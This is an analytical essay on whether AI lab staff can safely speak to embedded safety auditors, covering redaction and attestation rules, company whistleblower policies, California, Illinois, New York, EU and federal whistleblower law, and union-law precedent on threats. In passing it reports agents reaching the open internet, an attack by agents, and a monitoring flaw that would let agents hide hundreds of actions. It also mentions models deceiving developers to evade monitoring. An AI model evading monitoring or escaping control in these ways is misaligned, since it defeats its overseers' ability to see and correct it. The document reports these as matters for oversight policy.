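METR has sometimes described its redactions. Lucas Sato of METR said that those in its 2025 report on GPT-5 were details and exact wording from the "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI. He added that none of this affected METR's conclusions. The checklist redactions matter most for candour, because without the exact wording, an OpenAI employee with relevant knowledge would find it harder to notice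 that an assurance was too generous.

At the top of their report on the Hugging Face inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the auditors Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Reuters reports that METR and Redwood also told readers they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and that they stood by their findings.

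This is a useful assurance, but it covers only what mattered to the auditors' own conclusions, which were about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. A reader who wants to know how OpenAI's managers responded to warnings might consider different passages important. Wijk and colleagues also studied only a short period, from 26 June to 13 July according to the version on Redwood's website. By 26 May, OpenAI's internal team had noticed models reaching the open internet, and the two employees whose emails The New York Times saw had warned executives months before the attack. Both events fell outside the period studied, so an employee who told the auditors about them would have been raising something they had not come to investigate.

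OpenAI kept still more control over a pilot that began days after the attack. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

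OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so, though they could in some earlier evaluations. OpenAI had good reason to withhold much of the full report, since details of how to evade a monitor would help attackers. A note saying only that text had been removed from the summary seems less likely to help them. The researchers said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

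### The four agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give each assessor a separate subject. The commentator Zvi, who also writes as thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with conditions on the use of staff conversations |
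| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than METR proposed, with a second assessment still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Six weeks at first, and no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

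Zvi calls the four assessors good choices and is glad that OpenAI is admitting them, but points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI did not include this in the first phase. An employee who told the assessors that the company had skipped a promised safeguard would therefore be raising a matter outside their main task. A conscientious assessor might still listen, but would have weaker grounds to ask for the supporting records.

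As described earlier, the assessors have no access to Slack, and OpenAI controls whom they may talk to. An employee who is not on the approved list may hesitate to use informal channels, because the October dismissals have made doing so look dangerous. On 8 October Balesni wrote that former colleagues "worry their personal phones will be searched" for messages to the dismissed researchers and third parties, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed his account.

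All three dismissed researchers have criticised the November terms. In Zvi's summary, they argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and that the company is retreating from Altman's promise of employee-level access. They have a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support much of their second point, since an OpenAI employee's access does not normally end after six weeks or exclude Slack. Their first point is a prediction, and Apollo's and Transluce's first reports will give some evidence of how the company uses its powers. OpenAI says it designed the terms with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has yet to standardise such arrangements.

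### The attestation rule

Apollo has published the most detailed terms on how an auditor may use what employees say. It can publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

In Anna's case, Apollo would first look for independent proof. The test plan might show ten days and the computer logs four, in which case Apollo could publish the finding without relying on her. Without access to those records, Apollo would ask OpenAI to attest that the test lasted four days. If OpenAI confirmed this, the fact could appear in the report unless OpenAI obtained a redaction. If OpenAI declined, Apollo would report that it had sought an attestation on a matter and not received one.

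The rule has advantages. Employees misremember things, pass on rumours and sometimes have grudges, and requiring confirmation keeps an auditor from publishing one person's mistake as fact. A formal attestation is also harder to disown than an anonymous remark. If OpenAI confirms something that later turns out to be false, a regulator or court can ask who approved it. Once OpenAI has confirmed the length of the test, critics can no longer dismiss that figure as one unhappy engineer's complaint.

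But if an auditor asks for an attestation, the company learns that somebody has talked. If only two people knew about the shortened test, OpenAI could easily narrow down the source. Apollo could protect Anna by not asking, but it would then have to leave the fact out unless it found proof elsewhere.

The rule is also less suited to testimony about doubts, disagreements and the reasons behind a decision, which auditors most need from people and which are hardest to prove independently. A company can check whether a test lasted four days, but it can't readily confirm that "the team thought four days was too short", and it has little incentive to try. An auditor can still use such remarks to guide its questions and tests, but it may end up with a well-founded suspicion that it can express only as a limit on its conclusions.

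Publication rules affect Anna's willingness to speak as well. Let r be the chance that her statement reaches the public, and suppose for simplicity that she gains nothing unless it does. She then speaks if

r × B > p × L.

With the figures used earlier, B is 5 and the expected loss from speaking, p × L, is 3 even if nobody has threatened Anna, so she speaks only if r is above 60%. If she thinks the company will probably refuse to confirm what she says, she will keep quiet. This condition is too strict, because Anna may also care about helping the auditor look in the right place or persuading OpenAI to repeat the test, and neither benefit depends on publication.

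The right to disclose a refusal limits the damage, but how much depends on how selectively OpenAI refuses. If it confirms nine requests and declines a tenth about testing time before a launch, readers will reasonably wonder about that launch. If it declines almost every request, perhaps because its lawyers dislike formal statements, readers will learn very little from each refusal. Apollo would help readers by publishing the number of requests and refusals, if its agreement allows this.

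Under a separate rule, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This improves on the summer pilot, in which the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. Infobae, CNA and Clubic do not mention an attestation rule in Anthropic's terms for METR. If Anthropic has none, METR can publish an employee's unsupported statement more easily than Apollo can.

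### What company whistleblowing policies add

An employee whose concern falls outside an auditor's agreed scope might turn to the company's whistleblowing policy. Outsiders have had trouble comparing these policies because most developers kept them private. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full policy. The others included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. That count predates the first embedded evaluators, so it is little evidence of how the policies treat them.

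Three features of a policy decide whether it would help Anna. First, it has to cover what she wants to say, but many whistleblowing policies are written for reports of wrongdoing. If no law or company rule required a ten-day test, cutting it to four days was not a violation, so her answer could be important to an auditor without counting as a report of one. Anthropic told METR in 2025 that its whistleblowing policies covered its sabotage risk report. This helps because it ties the protection to a document auditors rely on.

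The auditor also has to be someone employees are allowed to report concerns to. Company policies usually direct employees to a manager, the legal department or a hotline, and allow reports to government. The Right to Warn signatories wanted an independent expert organisation on that list. An auditor the company has let into its offices would be an obvious candidate, but an employee can't assume that permission to talk to METR about alignment also protects a complaint about a manager.

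Somebody other than the manager involved has to investigate a complaint. A legal department knows the rules but also defends the company, so an employee may doubt its neutrality. Anthropic promised staff a route to the board in 2024, which partly answers that doubt. Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are listed companies, so the law requires them to give staff a confidential way to complain to the board's audit committee about accounting. That duty does not cover model safety.

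A developer could settle most of this with one sentence stating that it will treat a truthful answer to an auditor it has admitted as a protected report, even if the employee alleges no violation. It would still have to decide how to handle an employee who reveals a real secret while answering honestly.

### Whether narrower rules would protect the companies

Developers have strong reasons to keep some information secret. Training methods and model designs are expensive to develop, and a rival could copy them. Foreign governments and criminals want them too. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious users if it became public. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators might carry proprietary information to competitors.

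A secret shared with auditors can leak from more places. METR's list of *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed the systems METR exposes to the internet. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case. METR (2026) says it uses hardware-based logins, approved devices, a list of permitted software, and controls that let researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. These measures reduce the risk, but a developer that has spent billions on a model can reasonably ask for more.

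The companies have discussed two further safeguards that would affect candour. One is to have employees watch the embedded teams as they work. An observer might deter theft, but would also hear what colleagues tell the auditor. Company-owned devices that stay in the building might address much of the same danger without an observer, although OpenAI used both devices and escorts in its summer pilot. Neither measure can stop an evaluator from remembering a design and describing it to a rival.

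The other proposal is to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals and would be a small burden on staff. Applying it to whole organisations would be damaging, because few groups have the necessary skills and METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's terms already include a narrower solution. Its six METR researchers work under enforceable agreements, and the rest of METR, including colleagues on other projects with the company, cannot see their work.

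Developers could shrink many disputes over publication by separating the secret in a statement from the safety finding. The statements in this table are invented.

| What an employee tells the auditor | What the company may fairly protect | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| "We cut the test from ten days to four." | The launch date of an unreleased model | Publish after the launch |
| "This phrase still gets past the safeguards." | The phrase | Publish the weakness now and the phrase after a repair, if at all |
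| "The new design hides part of the model's reasoning." | How the design works | Publish the loss of readable reasoning without the technique |
| "My manager overruled my warning." | Usually nothing | No redaction, though the auditor should seek the manager's account |

The third row is the hardest. A source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information about a model's risks. OpenAI closely guarded the fact that Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. A competitor's engineers might have been able to guess the direction of the work from a report that mentioned only the loss of readable reasoning. Narrower rules would not satisfy the company in a case like that, and someone would have to decide whether the public's interest outweighed the commercial loss.

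Under the terms announced so far, the company decides and the auditor may object. That right is useful only if the auditor can risk upsetting the company. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Money can create similar pressure. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase of its work, although it thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such evaluations. One developer told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had paid private consultants for some of their work, but that payment did not depend on their findings. METR says it takes no funding from the large developers, though it accepts free access to their models, according to Clubic. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so developers'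 leverage over it comes mainly from access.

In September, evaluators published a letter of minimum conditions, which more than 200 researchers have signed. It calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR and Redwood praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them to investigate the Hugging Face attack. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

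## What whistleblower laws protect

A developer can rewrite its contracts and policies and is the first to interpret them. A whistleblower law protects an employee whether or not the employer agrees, but only for disclosures the law covers. An answer to an auditor or regulator qualifies only if the law protects that employee, recognizes the recipient, and covers the subject of the information. The law also determines what the employee can obtain if the employer retaliates anyway.

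OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so two California laws matter most. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, added protection for AI safety staff to the state's Labor Code. Section 1102.5 of that code, which is older, applies in every industry. New York and Illinois also have general whistleblower laws, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, adds a clause on AI to Illinois's law from January 2027. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since August 2026. The last row of the table lists a bill that Congress has not passed.

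| Law | Whom it protects | Recipients | Subject | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague able to investigate or correct the problem | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Lawsuit, early court order, legal fees |
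| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | Government agencies, public bodies holding inquiries, a superior, or a colleague able to investigate or correct the problem | A violation of any law or regulation | Lawsuit, damages, penalty of up to $10,000 per violation |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Any employee | Government bodies, superiors, board members, some contractors' supervisors; the AI clause names no recipient | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to health or safety | Lawsuit, reinstatement, back pay |
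| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, independent contractors | A supervisor or a public body | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Lawsuit, reinstatement, back pay |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | The company's reporting channel, public authorities, and in some cases the public | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Compensation, interim relief |
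| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal agencies, Congress, superiors | AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, failure to respond to a serious danger | Complaint to the Department of Labor, then a lawsuit |

None of these laws lists a private auditor as a recipient, though one reading of the Illinois law would include some auditors.

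### California's law for safety staff

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning employees whose jobs include dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include losing control of a model, if someone is injured as a result, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Anna would almost certainly qualify because she tests models for dangerous abilities. Her manager would too, because the definition does not exclude managers. A recruiter who overheard a conversation about the shortened test would not qualify. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

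The law also protects reports on only a narrow range of subjects. Anna must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that her employer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

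This standard is hard to meet for someone with an early doubt. Before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The conduct listed in the law includes an unsupervised cyberattack, but to use this part of the law, the employees would have needed grounds to expect harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Nobody has reported losses of that size from the attack that followed.

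Alternatively, Anna can report that her employer has violated the state's frontier AI law, which SB 53 also created. That law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks. A broken promise about testing can therefore violate state law, and an employee can establish this by comparing what her team did with what the company published, without having to predict a catastrophe. This will probably be the more useful basis for a report, but it gives a cautious company a reason to write a vague framework, since a promise to "test appropriately" is hard to break.

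A large developer must also let covered employees report such matters to it anonymously. It must update the employee on its investigation every month and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but not share a report with anyone accused in it. To use this channel, an employee needs only a good-faith belief. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with recognising that staff need a secure channel and reminders of their rights. Anonymity will not help Anna much if only two people know about the shortened test.

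### Proving retaliation

An employer that dismisses someone for a disclosure will usually give another reason, so the burden of proof matters as much as who may receive the disclosure. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that her protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the developer's action against her. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

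*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this discourages everyone still at the company from speaking up. A rule that made OpenAI prove its reason for the dismissal would help an employee in that position. But SB 53 would probably not have applied to her, since harm to children from a consumer product, however serious, is not a catastrophic risk as California defines it.

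SB 53 also lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order before the case is decided, such as one stopping a dismissal. The judge must consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees" as well as the harm to the person suing, and an appeal does not suspend the order. This suits the problem unusually well, because by the time an ordinary lawsuit ends, colleagues have long since decided what the dismissal means for them. However, a court can grant an order only after an employer has retaliated and someone has been willing to sue. An executive's joke to a team meeting would not be enough by itself (the next section covers remarks that break the law).

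From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised report each year on the disclosures received from covered employees. This will provide the first public count of such disclosures, though a low number will not prove that staff felt free to report.

### The older and broader California law

Section 1102.5 covers every employee, including recruiters. It protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency and testimony to any public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. Public bodies include state legislative committees, which SB 53 does not list as recipients. The burden of proof shifts to the employer as it does under SB 53.

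Although the section is old, three features make it useful to safety staff. It applies even if disclosure is part of the employee's job. It also forbids employers from retaliating even if they only believe that an employee has gone to the authorities or may do so. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a report can qualify even if the recipient already knew about the violation, so Anna could be protected for complaining about the four-day test to the vice-president who insisted on it.

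But the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a law or regulation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 objected to this limit because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The section also lets employers act against people who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, which may deter an engineer from reporting a concern about a model's design. SB 53's whistleblower provisions have no such exception.

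Together, the two laws protect more employees than SB 53's definition of a covered employee suggests. SB 53 expressly preserves other employees' right to report violations of the frontier AI law under section 1102.5, so the recruiter can safely tell the attorney general that the company broke its published framework. But she cannot safely report a danger that breaks no law, and even Anna is protected in reporting one only if it is catastrophic.

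### Europe's directive and code of practice

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects a much wider group. It covers contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders and people who help someone to report, as long as they learned of the breach through work. They must have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. The directive covers conduct that breaks the listed EU laws or defeats their purpose, which gives an employee somewhat more room than a strict test of illegality would.

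Under the EU's whistleblower directive, a person can report through the employer's own channel or directly to a public authority. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened its own channel in November 2025 and accepts anonymous reports. The directive protects people who go public, including through the press, only if further conditions are met, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure by the authorities to act in time.

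The remedies are strong on paper. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. She can seek interim relief and compensation. She is also not liable for violating a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach she reported, and she cannot sign any of these rights away.

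The AI Act also gives safety staff more to report than most US law does. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, so cutting a test short to meet a launch date could be a breach. But the EU's whistleblower directive takes effect through each member state's employment law. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report about a model sold in Europe, but it is doubtful that European law would protect her job.

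The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing offhand remarks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety chapter commits signatories to promoting a healthy "risk culture". Its examples of such a culture include leaders setting the tone, staff being able to challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns. Another example is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, whether by dismissal, poor evaluations or a hostile working environment.

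These measures are sensible, and most employees are more realistically threatened by a hostile environment or a bad evaluation than by dismissal. But the code is voluntary, and it presents the measures as indicators rather than separate duties that an employee could enforce in court. Its example on retaliation mentions information given to competent authorities, and a private evaluator is not a competent authority.

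### Federal law and the bill before Congress

No U.S. federal law specifically protects AI safety staff. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies, and of their contractors, who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 adds financial awards and further protection for people who report violations of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An engineer might be able to use these laws if she knew that her company had lied to investors about its safety tests, but not if she merely thought the tests were too short.

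The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people from liability for revealing a trade secret if they do so in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover disclosures to an auditor unless the auditor works for the government.

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, of security vulnerabilities that might let outsiders, including foreign governments, steal AI technology, and of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger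 that AI poses to the public.

This last category would close much of the gap in section 1102.5, because it covers lawful but dangerous conduct without requiring 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A reasonable belief would be enough. As introduced, the bill covers reports to federal regulators, law enforcement, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company who can deal with the problem. It does not list private auditors, so it would have helped the three dismissed OpenAI researchers only with concerns they had also raised with one of these recipients.

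In late September 2026, Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but that any senator can block. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. It has supporters in both parties, but if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Grassley would have to introduce it again.

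A federal law could also take protection away. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

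SB 53 would be an obvious candidate for displacement, although its whistleblower sections might survive if a court treated them as employment law rather than as regulation of model development. Section 1102.5 would be safer because it applies to all employers. But it would protect fewer reports if the state law that makes a developer follow its own framework were displaced, since breaking the framework would no longer violate state law. An employee could then rely on section 1102.5 only if the same conduct broke a federal rule. The draft's duty to publish a framework might be such a rule if it also required developers to follow what they published.

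### Whether speech to an auditor counts

Whistleblower laws mostly protect disclosures to people who can compel a company to change, such as a regulator or the employee's own superiors, and a private auditor normally can't do that. Legislatures also have reason to hesitate before protecting disclosures of confidential information to private organisations, because anyone can call themselves an auditor. But that objection is much weaker when the developer has chosen the auditor, bound it to secrecy and asked it to examine the company.

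If Korbak's account is right, communicating with METR was his job, and OpenAI dismissed him for how he did it. Section 1102.5 protects disclosures that are part of someone's job, but only to the recipients it lists, and METR is not one of them. He might have a better claim based on the warnings he gave inside the company, if the colleagues he warned had authority over him or could correct the problem, and if the warnings concerned a violation of law or a catastrophic danger. No court has considered any of this, and OpenAI says it did not dismiss anyone for raising concerns.

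New auditing laws would be a natural place to settle whether safety staff can speak freely to auditors. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, large developers there must hire a third party every year to check whether they comply with the state's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents.

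"Materials" most naturally means documents and data. The Illinois law gives the auditor no right to interview staff and does not require developers to let staff speak. Yet the audit report must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of them have real authority, which is hard to judge from an organisation chart. The report must also describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, so a conscientious auditor who was refused interviews could record the refusal there. The developer may restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality rules, which could make any interviews harder to use.

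The main whistleblower section of the Illinois law closely follows California's SB 53 and leaves auditors off the list of recipients. Its anonymous reporting process requires the same monthly updates and quarterly summaries as SB 53, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents it as an improvement. The Illinois section is weaker on enforcement, because the law gives private individuals no right to sue over violations and sets no penalty for retaliation.

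An Illinois employee would therefore have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which may protect some speech to auditors, perhaps without the Illinois General Assembly having intended it. The Act's new AI clause forbids retaliation against an employee who discloses, in good faith, any violation of the AI law. Unlike the Act's clauses on disclosures to government bodies and superiors, it doesn't specify a recipient. A literal reading would cover an employee who told an auditor that the company had broken its published framework, but a court might limit the clause to the usual recipients. No court has ruled on this yet because the clause doesn't take effect until January 2027. The duty to follow a framework begins a year after that, so until then there will be fewer violations to disclose.

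Another clause of the Whistleblower Act protects disclosures to a supervisor in an organisation that has a contract with the employer, such as a hired auditor. It also covers disclosures about lawful conduct that poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But it appears to apply only if the supervisor makes the employer aware of the disclosure. If the auditor kept Anna's name and information to itself, as she might prefer, this clause might not protect her.

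California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, sets up a scheme for approving "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary, so a developer that disliked an assessor's requests could stay out of it. The office's summary lists requirements for the assessors' expertise, methods and independence, but no duty on developers to make staff available.

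The other law, AB 1405, which the state enacted on the same day, concerns the registration of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version, summarised in LegiList's *AB 1405*, would have forbidden retaliation against employees for certain whistleblowing. In context, this seems to have meant retaliation by auditors against their own employees. Such a rule would be worthwhile, since an auditor's junior researcher may also hesitate to contradict a superior who wants to keep a client, but it would not protect the developer's staff.

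New York considered stronger protections but dropped them. The 2025 bill for its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, included an independent audit and a ban on retaliation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The replacement text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has neither. Employees there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. It now covers former employees and contractors, and people who reasonably but wrongly believed that their employer was breaking the law, according to JD Supra's *As a New York employer, what do I need to know*. The RAISE Act may still help employees indirectly from January 2027, because breaches of its rules will be violations they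 can report to a supervisor or public body.

A later New York State Senate bill, *S. 10373* (2026), would bring back a yearly outside check. Like the Illinois law, it gives the verifier access to documents and "any other materials" reasonably necessary, and it does not mention interviews or retaliation. But it would direct a state office to set by regulation the level of access developers must provide. The office could then require private interviews with staff without a new law.

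The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, also provides for external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so an employee cannot sue over a breach.

A legislature could fill the gap in SB 53 by adding to the list of recipients any external auditor whom the developer has engaged or the law requires. It could limit the protection to subjects within the audit and to auditors with a duty of confidentiality, which would address most concerns about trade secrets. It would also have to protect disclosures on more subjects, because if Anna can speak safely to an auditor only about violations and catastrophes, she has no protection for saying that her team "mostly" had enough time.

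### One shortened test, two listeners

Suppose Anna works in California for a large developer. She tells a contracted auditor that her team cut the ten-day test to four days, and later tells the state's attorney general the same thing. Whether the law protects each disclosure depends on whom she told and on what else she has reason to believe.

| What Anna reasonably believes | Telling the auditor | Telling the attorney general |
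|---|---|---|
| Four days was too short, but it broke no rule and created no catastrophic danger | No clear protection | No clear protection |
| The company's published framework promised ten days | No clear protection | Protection under SB 53 and section 1102.5 |
| The company published a materially misleading claim about catastrophic risk, based on the unfinished test | No clear protection | Protection under SB 53 and section 1102.5 |
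| The missing days left a specific and substantial danger that the model could help someone make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties | No clear protection | Protection under SB 53, even if the company broke no law |

The situation in the first row is probably the most common, and the one in which auditors most need staff to be candid. Going to a regulator does not solve Anna's problem in that situation, because neither California law protects an honest opinion that a lawful test was inadequate.

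Timing complicates the other rows. If the company dismisses her on Wednesday, before she has told the attorney general anything, she could still use section 1102.5 if she can show that her managers feared she would go to the authorities next, but that requires evidence of what they believed. If the company dismisses her on Friday, it can say that it did so because of Monday's conversation, which the law does not clearly protect, and that it would have dismissed her even if she had never contacted the attorney general.

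It is uncertain whether that defence would succeed. The company would have to prove that its reason was legitimate, which would be difficult if its agreement with the auditor allowed staff to discuss the test. Proving this would be easier if Anna had used an unapproved channel or revealed a design secret. She would have been in a stronger position if she had reported the broken promise to her manager or the attorney general before speaking to the auditor, though few people can do that when they are asked a question in an interview.

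Even a good legal claim may not change Anna's decision. In the earlier calculation, she lost 300% of a year's pay if she faced retaliation and gained 5% by speaking. Suppose she has a 50% chance of winning a lawsuit that would restore two-thirds of the loss. Her expected loss from retaliation then falls to 200% of a year's pay, and the chance of retaliation above which she stays silent rises from about 1.7% to 2.5%. If a manager's remark has raised her estimate of that chance to 5%, she still says nothing.

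## When a manager's remark is itself unlawful

Most whistleblower laws apply to rules, contracts or punishments, and an offhand remark is usually none of these. The vice-president who said "I see some of you have made new friends" didn't dismiss Anna, change her contract or forbid her to do anything. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers from making or enforcing a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents disclosure to the authorities, and from retaliating against people who disclose. SB 53 also covers contracts. A chief executive who tells staff that nobody may contact the attorney general has arguably made a rule, even if he never writes it down, but it would be hard to call a joke a rule.

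The Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts forbid employers to threaten or harass whistleblowers, and New York and Illinois treat a threat of dismissal as retaliation. But the federal laws protect only people who have already disclosed something, and the state laws protect only people who have disclosed something or threatened to. Anna had done neither when she heard the vice-president's remark. A law covers a remark that keeps someone from speaking in the first place only if it forbids the discouragement itself, and only a few do.

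### What the law on unions treats as a threat

US courts have examined employers' remarks most closely in disputes over unions. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who organise or act together over their working conditions, and forbids employers to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" them. It also lets employers express any opinion that contains no threat of reprisal or promise of benefit. The National Labor Relations Board enforces the Act, and federal courts review its decisions.

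In 1965 the wire weavers at the Sinclair Company in Holyoke, Massachusetts, were deciding whether to join the Teamsters union. The company's president told them that Sinclair was on "thin ice", that a strike could close the plant and that men of their age might struggle to find other work. One company pamphlet showed a grave for Sinclair among the headstones of other local firms. The union lost the election seven to six. The president had never said he would punish the weavers, but the National Labor Relations Board concluded that his messages, taken as a whole, had threatened their jobs, and it set the result aside.

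The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Board's decision in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969). The Court reasoned that employees depend on their employer for a living, so they tend to pick up implications that a "more disinterested ear" would dismiss. An employer may predict how a union will affect the business, but only if the prediction is based on objective fact and concerns consequences outside the employer's control. If the employer implies that it might act on its own initiative, the prediction becomes a threat. Sinclair admitted it had no basis for blaming unions for the other closures.

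Two remarks can frighten staff equally but get different results under this test. An executive with evidence could probably say "One bad report now and the funding round is dead" lawfully in a union dispute, because the remark is about what investors will do. "One bad report now and I'll have to rethink this team" is about what he will do himself.

It is less clear how dependent on their employer a court would consider safety staff. According to the U.S. Supreme Court transcript of the oral argument in *Gissel*, a lawyer quoted a judge's view that people in secure professions may not appreciate how vulnerable other workers are to "equivocal or veiled threats". A safety researcher whom rival developers want to hire has more choices than an ageing wire weaver, but may hold unvested equity worth several years' pay.

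### The salt mine and the stock options

Two more recent cases concern posts on Twitter, now X. In June 2019, on the day unionised staff at Vox Media walked out, Ben Domenech, publisher of the online magazine The Federalist, addressed a post to the magazine's account. He wrote that if any of the magazine's staff tried to unionise, "I swear I'll send you back to the salt mine." The Board found this an unlawful threat and ordered the company to have him delete it.

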